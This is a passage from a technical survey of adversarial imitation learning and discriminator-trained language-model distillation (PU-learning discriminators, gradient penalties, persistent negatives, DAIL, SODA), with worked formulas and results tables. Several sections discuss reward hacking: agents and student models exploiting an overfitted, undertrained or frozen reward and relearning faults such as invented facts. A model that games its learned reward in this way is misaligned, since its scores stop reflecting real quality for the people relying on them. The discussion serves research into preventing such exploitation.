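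Xu and Denil address both failures with positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier from labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mix of both classes. GAIL labels everything the agent does as negative, which becomes wrong once the agent starts to succeed. Xu and Denil instead label the demonstrations as successes and leave the agent's behaviour unlabelled.

Let $P$ be the demonstrations, $U$ the agent's behaviour and $N$ the failures hidden somewhere in $U$. Write $L_1$ for the average of $-\log D$ over a set, which is the loss if everything in it is a success, and $L_0$ for the average of $-\log(1-D)$, which is the loss if everything in it is a failure. If a share $\eta$ of the agent's behaviour succeeds and looks like the demonstrations, then

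$$L_0(U) = \eta\, L_0(P) + (1-\eta)\, L_0(N)$$

Rearranging this gives the loss on the failures without anyone having to find them. The discriminator's full loss is

$$\eta\, L_1(P) + \max\big(-\beta,\; L_0(U) - \eta\, L_0(P)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is an allowance for noise in small batches. The second term stands for a loss on failures, so its true value can't be negative. It turns negative when the discriminator memorises the demonstrations. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.5 and the discriminator gives 0.99 to every demonstration and 0.01 to everything the agent does. Then $L_0(P)$ is about 4.61 and $L_0(U)$ about 0.01, so the term is about −2.29. When it falls below $-\beta$, training pushes it back up. The discriminator can bring it back to zero by scoring half of the agent's behaviour as highly as the demonstrations. The loss doesn't specify which half, so the method relies on the network to pick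 the behaviour that looks most like success.

The same loss can train a discriminator to detect where a reward predictor may be unreliable. The positive examples are the labelled situations the predictor was trained on, where its scores are reliable, and the unsorted examples are the situations the agent encounters. When the discriminator outputs 0.5 or less for a situation, the agent receives zero reward instead of the predictor's score.

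Xu and Denil tested both versions on a two-legged walker and on an arm that lifts an object or stacks cubes, with rewards computed from camera images. Every method imitated the expert well on the walker task. On lifting, plain GAIL learned nothing. GAIL with randomly distorted images learned, but agents trained with the new loss learned faster and came close to the expert's performance. On stacking, the new loss beat GAIL by a wide margin but did not reach the expert's level. The guarded reward predictor matched training on the true reward in the lifting task. A common alternative, taking the lowest score from several predictors, worked at first on the walker, but the policy soon deteriorated because all the predictors were unreliable.

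The discriminators' scores support the explanation. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator still recognised the demonstrations it had trained on but rejected more and more new demonstrations by the same expert. The discriminator with the new loss accepted both sets of demonstrations and still rejected failures.

The main difficulty is choosing $\eta$. If it is too low, the discriminator classifies everything as a failure, and if it is too high, it classifies everything as a success. Xu and Denil had to find the best value for lifting, 0.5, by trial and error. They then kept it fixed, although the agent's real success rate rises during training.

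The remedy also doesn't work on every task. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested it on simulated robots with discriminators that didn't use images. The agent failed to learn expert-like behaviour in any environment. On the hopper, its score stuck at about 1,000, roughly what an agent earns when an untrained discriminator rewards it just for staying up. A different $\eta$ might have worked better. The remedy may also have had less to fix because a discriminator without images may have fewer irrelevant details to rely on.

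When the agent is a language model, one can often sort its answers by whether the final result is correct. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trains a discriminator on worked solutions to mathematics, science and medical questions. The positive examples include the model's own solutions if their final answers agree with the expert's. The negative examples are the model's other solutions and expert solutions into which a program or another language model has inserted errors. Both sets therefore contain the expert's and the model's writing styles, so the discriminator can no longer use style to separate them.

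A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 31% of the test problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the discriminator was trained only to separate expert solutions from the model's. It solved 56% when solutions were labelled by whether they agreed with the expert's answer. Adding the damaged expert solutions hardly changed the model's score but improved the discriminator. The probability that the discriminator scored a correct solution above a wrong one was 62% with the simple labels, 77% with answer agreement, and up to 85% with damaged solutions as well. Comparing final answers is very close to using a verifier, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as not needing one. The method therefore wouldn't help much with poems or grant proposals, which have no final answer to compare.

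### Rewards with sharp peaks

GAIL's original policy update uses each batch of behaviour once and throws it away. Off-policy methods keep past behaviour in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, which can reduce the practice an agent needs by up to a hundredfold. They usually depend on a value network $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. In the simplest version, the network learns to match the target

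$$r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action. The target contains the network's own latest estimate, so it moves as the network learns. In adversarial imitation the reward $r$ moves too, because the discriminator is also learning.

Blondé and colleagues argue that this makes an overfitted discriminator especially harmful. If the discriminator has memorised the expert's exact situations and actions, the reward has narrow peaks there and is low around them. A method that adds up rewards over a long stretch of behaviour dilutes each peak, but the value network's target uses only one or a few rewards at a time, so the peaks carry over into the value network. The policy then learns to choose actions at those peaks, even though slightly different actions would receive almost no reward.

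The remedy is the gradient penalty from Wasserstein GANs, which here penalises the discriminator when the slope of its output with respect to the state and action differs from a target value. Penalising only slopes above the target worked about as well, so an upper limit on the slope seems to be enough.

Without the gradient penalty, the agents in these experiments earned almost no reward. Spectral normalisation, which also limits the discriminator's slope, helped slightly in two of three environments. Adding random noise to the labels of the expert's data helped much more, but the agents still fell far short of the expert. With the penalty, they came close to the expert's score, and adding label noise as well improved it by almost nothing. The penalty made a substantial difference in every environment except the easiest.

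A smooth reward should also make the value network smoother. A small change in the current action changes each later situation a little, so a reward with a limited slope can change only a little too. This argument is weaker when the environment magnifies small changes from one step to the next, as when a slight stumble leads to a fall. Smoothing the value network directly, by adding noise to the actions in its targets, was not enough to make up for a sharp reward. Rescaling the returns by their running average and spread didn't help either, and sometimes made the results significantly worse. Blondé and colleagues suggest that those statistics become outdated because the reward keeps changing.

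They call the gradient penalty necessary, but only for off-policy training and within the computing time they had available. When they repeated the test with on-policy training, which has no replay buffer, agents learned well without the penalty. The penalty sped up learning on the hopper, a two-legged walker and the humanoid, but the ant and the half-cheetah reached their best scores sooner without it.

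*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* gives further evidence that the penalty does not always help. It reports GAIL's scores with on-policy training on three simplified Atari games, where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert. The average score was 0.85 with no restriction on the discriminator, 0.73 with a gradient penalty and 0.32 with spectral normalisation. The settings came from an earlier benchmark by Orsini and colleagues, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), so they may not have suited these games. The gradient penalty lowered the score on Asterix from 1.18 to 0.52 but raised the scores on the other two games.

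### A discriminator that forgets

GAD, which trains a student language model against a discriminator, updates the discriminator only on the student's latest answers. This keeps the discriminator up to date, but an old fault disappears from the training data as soon as the student stops showing it. The student may then develop the fault again.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, published by Meta researchers in September 2026, keeps the student's old answers in the discriminator's training data. An ideal discriminator's score for an answer is $\log(p/q)$, where $p$ is how often the teacher gives that answer and $q$ is how often it appears among the student answers used to train the discriminator. If half of those student answers are old, $q$ is the average of how often the student gave the answer in the past and how often it gives it now.

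Suppose that the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the student currently gives A 20% of the time and B 80%. With only the latest answers, A scores higher than B by

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \log 16 \approx 2.77$$

If the student recently gave each answer half of the time, mixing old and new answers equally gives $q = 0.35$ for A and $0.65$ for B. The gap shrinks to

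$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.35} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.65} = \log 7.43 \approx 2.01$$

The reward still favours A, but one unusual batch changes it less. In this example, though, the smaller gap would not affect the student. GRPO divides the rewards by their spread within each group of answers, so with only two kinds of answer the size of the gap cancels out. Old answers affect the student only if they change the order of the scores or, when there are at least three kinds of answer, their relative spacing.

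Suppose the student used to invent facts and has just switched to refusing to answer:

| Answer | Teacher | Student earlier | Student now | Score, latest answers only | Score, half old answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Invented | 5% | 49% | 1% | 1.61 | −1.61 |
| Refusal | 5% | 1% | 49% | −2.28 | −1.61 |

If the reward is trained on only the student's latest answers, inventing facts earns the highest score, because the student now does it less often than the teacher. The student would therefore start inventing facts again, much as a collapsed generator moves from one cluster of the data to the next. If half of the student's answers used for training are old ones, the correct answer scores highest.

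Old answers also bias the learned reward. Suppose the student in the two-answer example has caught up with the teacher and gives A 80% of the time, but the old answers are still evenly split. A then scores 0.77 higher than B, so the student keeps moving towards A and overshoots. The Meta researchers prove that old answers make the learned reward more accurate if they reduce its random error by more than the bias they add. To keep the bias small, they store only 4,096 comparisons, about 16 updates' worth, and drop the oldest first. The student itself trains only on new answers.

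They compared this with ordinary GAD on two students, using the GPT-5-Chat answers that Ye and colleagues had collected for GAD. Both methods used the same number of discriminator examples and updates. Three language models judged the results on four sets of prompts, with 50 meaning as good as a reference answer:

| Student | Judge | Fine-tuning | GAD | GAD with old answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
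| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Using old answers adds no discriminator training, and the average gains over GAD were between 1.0 and 2.0 points. Scores improved in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, though these are not 24 independent tests because they share prompts and answers. For the Qwen student, the gain over GAD was larger than GAD's own gain over fine-tuning according to two of the three judges.

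The evidence that old answers make training steadier is weaker because it comes from a single pair of runs. Over 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy, meaning how often it scored the teacher's answer above the student's latest one, fell below 50% six times with ordinary GAD and once with old answers. Its lowest value was 41% with ordinary GAD and 46% with old answers, and its standard deviation was 0.087 and 0.068, respectively. Each student produced its own answers for this test, so the difference may partly reflect the students.

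Ye and colleagues reported that GAD trained without reward hacking over a full run, and these figures don't contradict them. Six dips in 748 updates is less than 1%, and the discriminator recovered each time. Its average accuracy was about 90% with either method, so for most of training it could still usually tell the student's answers from the teacher's. GAD therefore seems fairly stable without old answers, which may help mainly by making the reward more accurate between the dips.

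Robotics researchers have used a similar method since 2018, when Kostrikov and colleagues adapted adversarial imitation to off-policy training. Their discriminator learns from a replay buffer filled by many past policies. The current policy also learns from this buffer, and its rewards come from a discriminator trained against a mixture of its earlier versions. Blondé and colleagues note that this mixture should in principle change more slowly than the current policy. In practice, small random batches from the buffer can differ a lot from one another, which makes the reward less steady again.

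### How much to train the discriminator

An undertrained discriminator gives noisy rewards that the agent can easily exploit. To counter this, Fanconi and colleagues train the discriminator on a buffer of the 50 most recent batches, update it three times for each policy update, and limit each reward so that a single extreme score doesn't dominate an update. They also train the discriminator for 250 steps before the policy starts to learn, which serves the same purpose as the discriminator's half of GAD's warm-up.

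Limiting the reward mattered little. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, accuracy was 57% with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, 52% with limits of −10 and 10, and 58% with no limit. Every run used the buffer and the extra updates, so this test doesn't show how much either contributed. RARO's results are better evidence for a buffer, since removing it eliminated nearly all of RARO's advantage over fine-tuning.

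There is no standard amount of discriminator training. Wu and colleagues, who trained a model to accompany live musicians, updated their discriminator only 67 times in 1,000 policy updates. Fanconi and colleagues updated theirs about 45 times as often as that, relative to the policy. Both choices could be reasonable, because Wu's discriminator sees only short chord sequences and may easily get too far ahead of the policy, while Fanconi's has the much harder task of judging mathematical reasoning.

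The frequency of rewards within an answer had a much clearer effect than the limit on their size. Fanconi and colleagues had the discriminator score either the end of each solution, every fifteenth token or every token. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems solved:

| Model | Fine-tuning | End only | Every 15 tokens | Every token | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
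| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |

One score per solution was best for all three models and came within about 3 points of a verifier. Across GSM8K and two harder sets of questions, it was the best of the three options in seven of nine cases. Scoring every token halved one model's accuracy but hardly affected another's. Fanconi and colleagues think that frequent scoring amplifies the discriminator's mistakes. The discriminator has all the reasoning available at the end of a solution, but near the beginning it often has too little to score reliably.

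Frequent scores are still useful for finding mistakes. When Fanconi and colleagues inserted a single error into a correct solution, the largest drop in the token scores came within seven tokens of the error in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. A developer could therefore train a model with one score per solution and use a separate token-level discriminator to locate errors in the model's solutions.

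The discriminator's accuracy was also an unreliable sign of progress in these experiments. In some runs, the learned reward rose and the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, as it should when imitation succeeds, but the model didn't solve more problems. This happened more often with frequent scores. Fanconi and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on a separate set of problems with known answers, so their final figures leave out any later decline. Without such a set, it would be hard to know when to stop training.

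### A reward formula found by search

People have usually derived reward formulas such as GAIL's and AIRL's from a measure of distance between the agent's behaviour and the expert's. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* instead searched for a formula that works well in practice.

The search started from four known formulas, including GAIL's and AIRL's. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, repeatedly combined pairs of formulas into new ones. To test each candidate, a program trained an agent with it and measured the Wasserstein distance between the agent's behaviour and the expert's. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best formula was

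$$r(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(x)\,\big[\tanh(x) + 1\big] = \sigma(x)\,\sigma(2x)$$

where $x$ is the discriminator's unbounded score, which estimates the log density ratio. The paper calls the resulting method DAIL. The formula differs from GAIL's at both ends:

| Score $x$ | GAIL's reward | AIRL's reward | DAIL's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.13 | −2 | 0.002 |
| −1 | 0.31 | −1 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.25 |
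| 1 | 1.31 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 2 | 0.86 |

An almost random policy typically scores near −2. At that score, GAIL's reward is still about 18% of its value at a score of 0, while DAIL's is less than 1%. Most of the agent's behaviour during training scored between −1 and 0, a range over which DAIL's reward rises eightfold and GAIL's roughly doubles. DAIL's reward also never exceeds 1, so a very confident discriminator can't produce a huge reward.

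The limit alone doesn't explain the improvement, because two simpler formulas, $\sigma(x)$ and $\sigma(2x)$, have the same limits of 0 and 1 but did worse. They give higher rewards for nearly random behaviour, which suggests that the low end of the curve matters more. This would also fit Fanconi and colleagues' finding that limiting extreme rewards made little difference.

On Space Invaders, the game used for the search, DAIL brought the agent 20% closer to the expert's behaviour than GAIL did and raised its score by 12.5%. These figures probably overstate DAIL's advantage, because the search selected the formula for that game. DAIL also beat the older formulas on average on two other simplified Atari games and five simulated robots, which is a better test, although AIRL had a slightly higher median on the robots. A second search found formulas with almost the same shape.

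DAIL's advantage over GAIL depends on how the discriminator is trained. DAIL did better than GAIL with three of five ways of restricting the discriminator and worse with the other two. The biggest difference was with spectral normalisation, where DAIL scored 0.80 and GAIL 0.32. DAIL's reward is never negative, so it favours staying alive, as GAIL's does. This may account for much of DAIL's advantage over AIRL in games where a mistake ends the episode.

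### Doing without a moving discriminator

All of these remedies further complicate an already complicated method. *SODA* tests whether a language model can be distilled without training a discriminator alongside it. Before training starts, the student answers every prompt once. It then trains briefly on the teacher's answers. After that, it trains by DPO, with the teacher's answer to each prompt preferred and the student's original answer rejected. There is no discriminator, and the student writes no new answers during training.

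The method still has much in common with adversarial training. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely it has become than under a reference model, which here is the student after its brief training on the teacher's answers. Because DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss, an ideal student ends up with

$$q(y) \propto q_w(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q_0(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p$ is the teacher, $q_0$ the original student, $q_w$ the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. An agent would reach the same policy by training against an ideal discriminator frozen at the start, with a KL penalty to hold it back.

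So in theory, this approach can overshoot, as other frozen rewards do. For example, if the teacher gives A 80% of the time, the original student 20% and the reference model 50%, then with $\beta = 1$ the ideal student gives A 94% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ raises that percentage further. Real training presumably stops well before reaching the ideal.

With GPT-4o as the judge, SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of four students and four sets of prompts, with an average lead of 0.9 points. On GAD's main set of chatbot prompts, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 51.5 against 50.8 for GAD, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 51.8 against 50.3. The GAD scores were taken from Ye and colleagues' paper rather than a new run, so a lead of under a point is weak evidence that SODA produces better students. Even if the two methods produce equally good students,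 SODA's time saving is large enough to matter. Training the Qwen student took about 4 hours instead of 40 on the same eight chips and used 27% less memory.

The rejected answers have to come from the student itself. Using another model's answers instead lowered the scores of two 3-billion-parameter students by about 1 point, and using deliberately bad answers from GPT-4o-mini lowered them by 1.5 to 2.2 points. The student's newer answers also worked less well than its original ones. Switching to answers written after 100 steps of training lowered the Qwen student's score from 49.2 to 48.5, and switching after 200 steps lowered it to 47.8. The Llama student's score fell in the same way. *SODA* suggests that the student's later answers are no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, so there is less to learn from rejecting them.

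This appears to conflict with the many experiments in which a frozen discriminator led to reward hacking. The difference may be that SODA's student never produces answers for a frozen reward to score, so it can't stumble on a high-scoring trick and learn to repeat it. For the same reason, nothing corrects a fault that first appears during training. Methods without a separate reward predictor can also over-optimize, with quality rising and then falling much as it does with a frozen predictor.

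A frozen reward did much worse when robots trained against it by trial and error. Blondé and colleagues tested Random Expert Distillation, which learns a reward from the demonstrations and freezes it before the agent trains. The agents got stuck in every environment. Once an agent roughly resembled the expert, its rewards were all nearly the same, so they gave it little signal for improving, and it stayed upright until time ran out. A retrained discriminator would have been trained to detect whatever differences remained.

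SODA also depends on the student being much weaker than its teacher. Its developers restrict it to small models, because a student with 72 billion parameters or more might give first answers as good as the teacher's, and DPO would still train the student to avoid them. GAD also labels every student answer as the worse one, but its discriminator can learn to give equally good answers the same score.
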